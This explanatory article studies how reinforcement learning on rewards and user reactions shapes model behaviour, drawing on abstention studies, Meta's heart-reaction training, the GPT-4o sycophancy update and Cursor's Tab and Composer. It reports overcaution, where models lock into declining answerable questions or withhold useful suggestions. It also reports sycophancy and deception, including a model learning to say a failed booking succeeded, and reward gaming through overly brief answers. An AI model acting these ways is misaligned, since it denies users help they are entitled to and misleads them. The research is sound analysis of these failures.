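Whether the policy gets stuck depends on how quickly it learns to decline and how quickly it learns to answer correctly. Accuracy is likely to improve more slowly, because the policy can decline every question in the same way, but the right answer varies from question to question. Suppose the policy starts by answering 90% of questions, with 40% accuracy, and that both its accuracy and its tendency to decline follow the expected policy-gradient update. The table compares different step sizes for accuracy relative to those for declining.

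| Relative size of the steps in accuracy | Lowest share of questions answered | Time to reach 70% accuracy, compared with a policy that always answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 68% | 1.2 times as long |
| 1/200 | 0.4% | 34 times as long |
| 1/300 | 0.0001% | about 110,000 times as long |

In all three cases, accuracy eventually passes 50% and the policy starts answering again, because the expected update never reaches zero. But in the last case, the policy answers only one question in a million at its lowest point. A real run draws a limited number of samples, so it would probably never include the answers required for recovery.

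### What practice is worth

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment very close to this example. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on factual questions that it initially got right 38.7% of the time. In the last column, a right answer counts as +1, a wrong one as −1 and declining as 0.

| Reward during training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score per 100 questions |
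|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| +1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
| +1 if right, 0 if declined, −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| KARL (practice first, then caution) | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |

Training without a reward for declining raised accuracy to 56.3%. The model trained to decline ended below its starting accuracy, but it still earned more of its own reward than the model that always answered would have, because it avoided most of the wrong answers. Declining was therefore partly a sensible choice. But KARL scored higher still, as it did in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four sets of questions, so policies trained with the ordinary reward for declining usually earned less than they could have.

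Gao and colleagues trace this to groups of responses that contained only wrong answers and refusals. Such groups were common early in training, and the refusals in them had a positive advantage. In the run with the smallest batches, the model soon refused every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it rescales the advantages within each group. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, rewarding refusals 0.1 more than wrong answers has the same effect as rewarding them 1 more. This probably explains a result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). When declining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions answered dropped abruptly, even though a perfect policy would decline only questions it gets right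 less than 5% of the time. Raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference.

### An order of learning or a lock-in?

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (December 2025) reported a case in which models learned caution before accuracy. The team trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B for 140 updates on trivia, mathematics and questions calling for long answers. A quarter of the mathematics problems had no answer. On short questions, a right answer earned a reward of 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and a badly formatted response −0.2.

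On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers dropped steeply until about step 40, while its accuracy rose only slightly. Accuracy climbed steadily once the rate of wrong answers levelled off. The table shows these rates before and after training for the version of the method that Wang and colleagues preferred. The last column shows the remaining responses, which should be mostly refusals.

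| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, TriviaQA | 36.5% → 45.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% | 2.0% → 26.2% |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% | 0.4% → 25.7% |
| MiMo, SimpleQA | 1.9% → 2.2% | 51.1% → 14.2% | 47.0% → 83.6% |
| Qwen3, SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% | 26.7% → 85.2% |

On TriviaQA, the model first became cautious and then more accurate, so its early caution didn't lock in. But the models were unlikely to get stuck declining under this reward, because answering earned more reward than declining at any accuracy above 10%, and MiMo started at 36.5%. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions, accuracy was around 2%, so declining was the better choice and training barely helped. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model without the reward for refusing, so their results can't show whether early caution delayed the gain in accuracy.

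The refusals also depended on the prompt, so the model had not learned to be cautious in general. In a separate test, half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When Wang and colleagues left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, observed something much closer to a lock-in. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose reward on average. The model's first token had to indicate whether it would answer or refuse. On 500 other questions that it could usually get right, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When the researchers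 forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

All three runs gave this result. In control runs, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. The penalties on hard questions in the original runs had evidently taught the model to decline in general.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 updates before recovering, and ended at a median of 100% and a mean of 65%. The same kind of reward can therefore stop one model from answering for a long period and another through the end of training. Che and colleagues built their mixtures to meet the conditions for collapse and tested only refusals made at the first token, so ordinary chat training may behave differently.

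A KL penalty does little to prevent this at the usual strength. If accuracy stays at 40% and β is 0.01, the optimal policy in the earlier example answers about 2 questions in 100 million. Che and colleagues add that the penalty's gradient towards the reference model shrinks as the policy stops answering. The gradients from the reward and the penalty are both multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering, and this factor approaches zero as a does. An entropy bonus has the same weakness. A bonus of 0.1 would keep the example policy answering 12% of the time, often enough to keep practising, but at 0.01 it would answer about twice in a billion questions. Forward KL would keep the minimum probability of answering much higher.

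### What developers and raters asked for

Alternatively, an assistant may refuse because its reward favours refusals, in which case more exploration would not change its behaviour. Some of Anthropic's results support this explanation. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful reply over the more evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness scores of the older kind of RLHF model fell late in training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive. A model trained on an AI system's feedback was "virtually never evasive". The rating guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) directly discourage bare refusals by scoring them 0 for harmlessness and reserving scores of 2 and 3 for well-reasoned replies.

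Developers sometimes choose to make their systems refuse more requests. In September 2026, Anthropic said that separate filters for its model Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign security requests as a safety margin.

Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% across 21 open models, but were fairly stable within model families. They infer that training objectives matter more than size or architecture. This fits the rival explanation, but developers often reuse their training methods, so models in a family could share a failure to explore. The audit found no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Airavata, which refused the most harmless prompts, still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

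Some refusals fit neither explanation well. Llama 3 refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory. Developers are unlikely to have wanted this, and the model had probably learned to react to the mention of a religious group. XSTest identified this kind of reaction to surface wording as a main cause of false refusals.

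Researchers could test whether a policy refuses because the reward model favors refusals or because training missed helpful replies that would have scored higher. They could have the same reward model score helpful replies to the refused prompts, written by people or another model. Refusals would score higher under the first explanation, and helpful replies under the second. Researchers could also start training from a policy that rarely refuses, using the same reward model. If that run stayed helpful while an ordinary run ended in refusals, the difference would come from the replies each policy had tried.

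Che and colleagues ran what amounts to the first test by forcing answers. Answering would have earned more reward than silence, which points to a failure of learning. KARL provides the opposite case for the second test. When Gao and colleagues began with practice alone, the model stopped declining altogether. Rewarding it for declining in the next stage had no effect, because it never produced a refusal to reward. Neither study involved a commercial assistant or human raters.

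Both explanations are partly right in the case of Bai and colleagues. The researchers didn't want evasive replies, but the question they asked crowdworkers could not identify good replies. More varied responses would have helped only if the crowdworkers had also received different instructions.

### Getting a model to engage

Bai and colleagues partly solved their problem by training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts, for which a stock refusal gets little reward. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response to each hostile prompt instead of the worst response. For Claude 3, Anthropic collected harmless prompts that Claude 2.1 had refused and used them to measure and guide improvements.

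Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained on such look-alike prompts together with prompts designed to trick the model into unsafe replies. A reply earned a reward only if it was safe and did not refuse a harmless request, so refusing everything no longer paid. Their full method, WaltzRL, adds a second model that gives feedback:

1. The chat model writes a reply.
2. The feedback model decides whether the reply is unsafe or an over-refusal and, if so, writes advice.
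3. The chat model revises its reply once.
4. The feedback model earns more reward if the revision improved the reply, and less if it made the reply worse.

Both models learn during training and remain in use afterwards. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of harmless prompts, OR-Bench and FORTRESS, and on three sets of attacks.

| System | Refused, OR-Bench | Refused, FORTRESS | Unsafe replies to attacks |
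|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 6.0% | 26.5% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 48.7% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Chat model trained alone | 11.9% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| Chat model trained alone, with the filter | 20.7% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| WaltzRL | 9.9% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The fall in refusals came mostly from the reward and the look-alike prompts, since training the chat model alone already lowered them to 11.9%. The feedback model mainly reduced unsafe replies, without the extra refusals that a filter causes. Refusals hardly changed on FORTRESS, and the large gain on OR-Bench may partly reflect familiarity, since the training prompts included others from that collection.

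The content of the advice also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues used the correct labels to give the original model a standard instruction not to over-refuse, it still refused 28.2% of the OR-Bench prompts. They suggest that a model needs a reason before it will write something that looks risky.

KARL keeps the model attempting factual questions during training by changing the reward over time. In the first stage, only right answers earn a reward on half of the questions. On the other half, declining also earns a reward, but only if none of the sampled answers is right. The second stage applies this rule to every question. Accuracy was 42.7% with both stages and 36.0% without the first.

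Che and colleagues remove the option of declining from training. Their model answers every question and reports its confidence, and developers afterwards set the confidence level below which it should stay silent. The reward combines correctness with the accuracy of the reported confidence, because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could gain by giving obviously wrong answers and reporting low confidence in them. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%.

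In long answers, caution can mean leaving things out. Wang and colleagues rewarded a long answer only if every claim in it was correct, with a small penalty for lack of detail. On LongFact, a test of long factual answers, MiMo's average number of claims fell from 23.3 to 15.9, while the share of correct claims rose from 84.7% to 91.2%. Wang and colleagues describe overly brief answers as a way of exploiting the reward. Rewarding the model for making more claims restored some detail but gave the lowest accuracy of the three penalties they compared.

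## ChatGPT and Meta AI: training on thumbs-up and heart reactions

A policy can converge on pleasing people as easily as on declining requests. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each described training a chat assistant on users' reactions to its replies. Meta's model received more heart reactions, but it also learned to say goodbye too early. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users. Users usually react before they can find out whether a reply was any good.

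### Predicting hearts at Meta

In the Meta AI chatbot, users can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a reaction that was clearly positive, common enough to train on and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test that link, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After adjusting for first-day use, they found that a rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

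This is weak evidence that earning more hearts would keep users. People who already like the chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so an increase of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate. Even if hearts made people return, the largest gain in the study would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

Han and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, P[Love], to predict whether a reply would get a heart. The training data was a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. A tenth of the replies had hearts, a far higher share than in normal use, to give the model enough positive examples. All other replies were labeled negative, so a good reply that nobody reacted to had the same label as a bad one.

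Given one reply with a heart and one without, P[Love] scores the first higher about 85% of the time. But the two replies come from different conversations, so the model can do well just by recognising the conversations in which people give hearts. Han and colleagues tested this kind of training on a public dataset of comparisons, and accuracy was only 3% lower with single labelled replies than with pairs. That test was easier because each label came from comparing two replies to the same prompt.

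Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users reacted with a heart in live tests. Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation does not show how reliable the score is once a policy starts to exploit it.

### What the live test gained

The policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote four replies to each prompt, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one under a KL penalty. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, safety and hearts, each on its own set of prompts. Han and colleagues fixed the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts.

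| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate with real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from users. The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain is 0.7% to 19%. The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person can send many.

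Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between such scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the preference formula, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

Training for heart reactions mainly made the replies more cheerful. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, and they relied on the safety reward to offset this.

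The aggressive version also overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending love!" Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Both the goodbye and the heart resulted from a pleasant conversation ending, but the policy could produce only the goodbye, so it began to say goodbye to people who had not finished. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

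Each reward model had its own prompts, so the helpfulness model probably never scored the replies in which the policy learned this habit. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. In their experiment, they limited the problem by keeping the weight on hearts low. A developer who looked only at hearts would have chosen the aggressive version, because a heart on a goodbye doesn't show what a follow-up question would have led to.

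### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or more likely to please the user at the expense of sound judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

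The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The company believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had likely amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, states that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that signal contributed.

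An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.2 above a flattering one. If the reference model gives both equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the frank reply 88% of the time. Suppose the developer then adds two signals that each favour flattery by 0.4. If only one is added, with a fifth of the total weight, the frank reply still leads by 0.08 and is given 69% of the time. If both are added, with a fifth each, the frank reply trails by 0.04 and is given 40% of the time. With β at 0.01, adding the second signal would cut the share of frank replies from almost 100% to 2%.

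OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test partly measured the same reactions that the new reward had trained the model to earn. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good.

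### Why more random sampling would not have helped

In the question-answering experiments, models stopped giving answers that would have earned more reward. With ChatGPT and Meta AI, a franker reply might have earned less reward even if the policy had tried it often. Someone who hears that their business plan has a serious flaw may leave a thumbs-down that day and be grateful a year later, but only the thumbs-down enters the training data. An entropy bonus would keep the policy giving some frank replies without improving their scores, and an optimism bonus would fade as the poor reactions came in.

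Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They compare the starting model's replies that agree with a user's false belief to its replies that correct it. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy agrees more often than the starting model exactly when the agreeing replies have a higher average exp(r/β) than the correcting ones. Sampling several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one also increases agreement if agreeing replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies.

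More samples can therefore make the problem worse. Suppose that 5% of a policy's replies contain an unnecessary goodbye and that the reward model always scores these highest. Choosing the best of four replies, as Meta did, would select one with a goodbye 19% of the time, rising to 56% with 16 replies.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to reply that the booking had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error. The model was safety-trained at the start and explored only by random sampling, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues suggest that the training method was good at picking up subtle changes that raised the reward.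 A policy can become more flattering in small steps that each raise the reward slightly, so it doesn't need to find a rare reply by chance. The researchers expect better exploration to make manipulation more effective.

### What a longer-term signal would need to measure

A better signal would record how things turned out after the user acted on a reply. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two shopping assistants trained on simulated feedback. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated shopper had found out whether the product met their needs. Two hundred people then tried the assistants, half using each.

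| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, so an A/B test based on those ratings would not have shown that one was much worse. However, shopping is an easy case because participants could learn within minutes whether a product met a stated requirement. Career advice may take years to judge, and many other things affect the result.

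Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed judgements from everyday use. Their browser extension asked people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asked again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on it. Eight people gave 71 pairs of ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust fell in 32 pairs and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy described by ChatGPT, then learned that it had been repealed. The fall in trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the other four qualities tested did not change significantly.

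Return visits are easier to record, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the *New York Times*, describes a candidate for the April update that won A/B tests because users returned more often. OpenAI's model behaviour team had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) announced work on measuring long-term usefulness, but the company continued to track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

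Even a delayed rating covers only the reply that the person received. To learn how a franker reply would have done, a developer has to randomly give similar users different replies and compare the outcomes. If about half of users succeed at their task, reliably detecting a difference of one percentage point takes roughly 40,000 users per version. The result would show which version is better, but not which replies made the difference. Coding assistants get faster feedback because users accept or reject each suggested change.

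### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message can explain what was wrong with a reply. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of user messages, people tried again and gave feedback, such as a correction or a clarification. Only 1.25% contained praise.

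Their first method, user-guided rewrites, has the model revise its reply using the user's follow-up message, then trains it with DPO to prefer the revision to the original. The revision can be a reply that the model would rarely have sampled otherwise. In the spreadsheet example, a thumbs-down on a hedge makes hedging less likely but does not provide a better reply. If the user writes "just give me the formula", the model can try to write it straight away, even if it normally hedges 95% of the time.

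The second method also covers requests without a follow-up. It summarises each user's preferences from earlier conversations, samples 64 replies and has a reward model score them using that summary. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a training pair.

Jin and colleagues applied both methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An OpenAI model compared its replies with ChatGPT's original ones, and the Llama model's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with rewrites and 51.3% with the second method. Rewriting replies without seeing the users' follow-up messages raised it to 46.3%, so those messages accounted for less than a third of the gain from rewrites. Ten people preferred the two trained models to the original Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out mistakes in mathematics solutions without correcting them. Training on rewrites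 raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

The feedback was noisy. Without a reward model to filter out poor examples, rewrites gained only 2.5 points in the user-based evaluation, compared with 23.4 points with filtering. The method therefore still depends heavily on a reward model. Jin and colleagues had also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so the users' complaints referred to replies that were no longer in the data.

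In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model from users' follow-up messages without the rewrite or the reward model. They show the model the follow-up message and recalculate the probability of each token in its earlier reply. The change in log probability is that token's advantage. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no" and complains about a longer answer, the extra words become less probable and get a negative advantage. Training on 14,000 conversations raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on the same test but lost 1.2 points on difficult prompts in another test.

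Automatic judges may underestimate the value of follow-up messages. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise replies from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, a language-model judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A language model also decided which problems counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. It agreed with them much more closely on errors that the researchers had planted, where feedback also raised the share fixed, from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

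Follow-up messages can reveal only the problems users notice. A user who believes a flattering or false reply has no reason to correct it, and one who wrongly disputes a correct reply could teach the model to give in. Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed set of conversations, but they expect much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its users.

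## Cursor: training a coding assistant on its users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor that includes its own AI models. The company became part of SpaceX in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026). One of its models, Tab, suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and another, Composer, carries out whole tasks on request. Cursor has trained both on users' reactions and released new versions several times a day. The results for both models are the company's own figures.

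Programmers react to a suggested edit much sooner than chat users can judge a piece of advice. But they can't react to a suggestion the model doesn't show, or reject code it doesn't write. Tab learned to make fewer suggestions. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward.

### How Tab learns when to show nothing

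Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a training loop that was running by October 2025:

1. Cursor releases a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to its users.
2. The system records which suggestions they accept and reject.
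3. A policy update trains the model on these reactions.
4. The updated model becomes the next checkpoint.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. It keeps the loop short because each update leaves the old suggestions out of date, and training on them would be off-policy.

A simpler way to avoid bad suggestions is to filter them. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, did this with a small separate model. The model used 11 features to score each situation, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that users would probably reject.

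To illustrate the reward, Jackson and colleagues give an accepted suggestion +0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. Three rejections cancel out one acceptance. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Tab's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

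RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (October 2025) described an attempt outside Cursor to rebuild its training loop with open-source software. The rebuilt system counted a suggestion as rejected if the user didn't press Tab within ten seconds or made another edit. The developers could not use GRPO, because a user sees and reacts to only one response to each prompt. They had too few real users to test the loop, so a language model scored the suggestions. The coding model also had to make a suggestion every time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model can choose to show nothing.

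When Tab shows nothing, its reward is 0 whether or not the user would have welcomed a suggestion. Training can therefore correct a mistaken tendency to show nothing only when the model sometimes shows a suggestion anyway. As with chat models that decline, the correction weakens as this happens less often. It is about 25 times as strong when the model shows a good kind of suggestion half the time as when the model shows it 1% of the time.

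### Fewer suggestions and a higher accept rate

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, with 21 fewer interruptions.

This may reflect better judgement, but a model that had wrongly given up on some good suggestions could produce nearly the same totals. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. In one case, the new model drops 20 suggestions, none of which users had accepted, and leaves the rest unchanged. In another, users had accepted 8 of the 20 it drops, an above-average rate, but it also improves the remaining 80, raising their acceptances from 22 to 30. Both cases end with 30 acceptances out of 80, but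 in the second, users would have accepted 38 if the model had kept making the suggestions it dropped.

GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature much like Tab. The last column of the table assumes that the number of requests stayed the same and that the accept rate covers only suggestions that users saw.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Implied number accepted |
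|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's developers improved Copilot with reinforcement learning, but the reward came from a large reasoning model that graded the suggestions, not from users' reactions. They deliberately reduced the number of suggestions after programmers complained that there were too many. A model can therefore show fewer suggestions and have more of them accepted without a loop like Cursor's, so Tab's similar figures do not by themselves indicate lost exploration. The April release shows that a better model can make more suggestions and still raise its accept rate.

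Caution can also come from the training data. GitHub first trained its model on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended to avoid editing unfinished code and often made no change at all. It performed worse than an ordinary language model, and GitHub replaced the data with recordings of people editing code.

A higher accept rate may also mean that the suggestions have become easier. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally aimed to maximise Copilot's accept rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep in their code. Cursor's post gives no such figure for Tab.

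### The hot stove effect

A system that stops trying whatever has gone badly will fail to correct some of its mistakes. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They argued that people and organisations seem averse to risk and change because anyone who repeats successful actions tends to reject options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones.

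Suppose that users accept one kind of suggestion 40% of the time, well above the 25% threshold, and that the system judges it after ten showings. The chance of at most two acceptances is

0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ + 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ ≈ 17%.

The system then estimates an accept rate of 20% or less and stops showing this kind of suggestion. It gets no further reactions, so the estimate stays wrong. If the system instead rechecks the accept rate each time it shows another one, the chance that it drops this kind of suggestion at some point rises to about 26%.

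The system corrects errors in the other direction as it collects more data. A kind of suggestion that users accept only 10% of the time has a 7% chance of three or more acceptances in its first ten showings. If it gets three, the system keeps showing it. If users then accept nine of the next 90, its acceptance rate falls from 30% to 12%, and the system drops it.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but has a drawback. If the system waited for 100 showings before its first decision, it would wrongly drop the 40% suggestion less than one time in a thousand, but it would also show every useless kind of suggestion 100 times. At an accept rate of 10%, the extra 90 showings would lose 13.5 units of reward under Cursor's illustrative scheme.

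A policy like Tab might never stop sampling an option entirely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that sample an option less often, rather than not at all, when they think it is worse. The bias remains because these learners still gather less new evidence about options they underestimate than about options they overestimate.

The example exaggerates the danger for common suggestions, because Tab handles so many requests that it will show each common kind far more than ten times. Tab also doesn't keep a separate tally for each kind, so reactions to one suggestion change how it treats similar ones. An unlucky start should therefore matter mainly for rare cases, such as an unusual programming language. However, even a correct estimate can go out of date. Users may rightly reject a kind of edit that the model is bad at. If the model stops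 showing those edits and later becomes good enough at them, the reward can't reflect the improvement.

Personalised filters have less data to work with. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 66,329 logged suggestions from a large technology company to predict, before a suggestion was shown, whether the programmer would accept it. The predictions were 92% accurate on a test set balanced between acceptances and rejections, and the programmer's own past accept rate was one of the most important inputs. If a company used such a filter, someone who had rejected a few early suggestions would see fewer, and so would have fewer chances to raise their accept rate. Jiang and colleagues calculate a programmer's history over only seven days, so early rejections would stop counting after a week. Denrell and March expect this kind of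 forgetting to reduce the bias.

Cursor could find out whether Tab has lost good suggestions by having it generate suggestions where it would normally show nothing. The company could keep these hidden and compare them with what the user typed next. This wouldn't disturb users, but it would miss suggestions they would have accepted despite typing something different. A more direct test would show users a small random share of the withheld suggestions. If users accepted fewer than 25%, withholding them would be justified, but if they accepted 40%, Tab would be losing useful ones. About 43 showings are enough to put a 40% accept rate two standard errors above the 25% threshold. Showing one extra suggestion per million requests would produce 400 showings a day, enough to test nine kinds of suggestion.

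### Composer's five-hour loop

Unlike Tab, Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code in several places before the user judges the result. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs the work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues therefore added training on real sessions, which they describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026).

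In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. The new checkpoint must then pass a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, before users get it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. The reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

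Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no margins of error.

All three measures could improve if the model avoided difficult work. If the first measure counts only the edits Composer made, skipping risky edits would raise it. Asking a short question also takes less time than making an edit, and it gives the user no faulty code to complain about. To rule this out, a company also has to track how often the model makes edits.

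### Clarifying questions in place of edits

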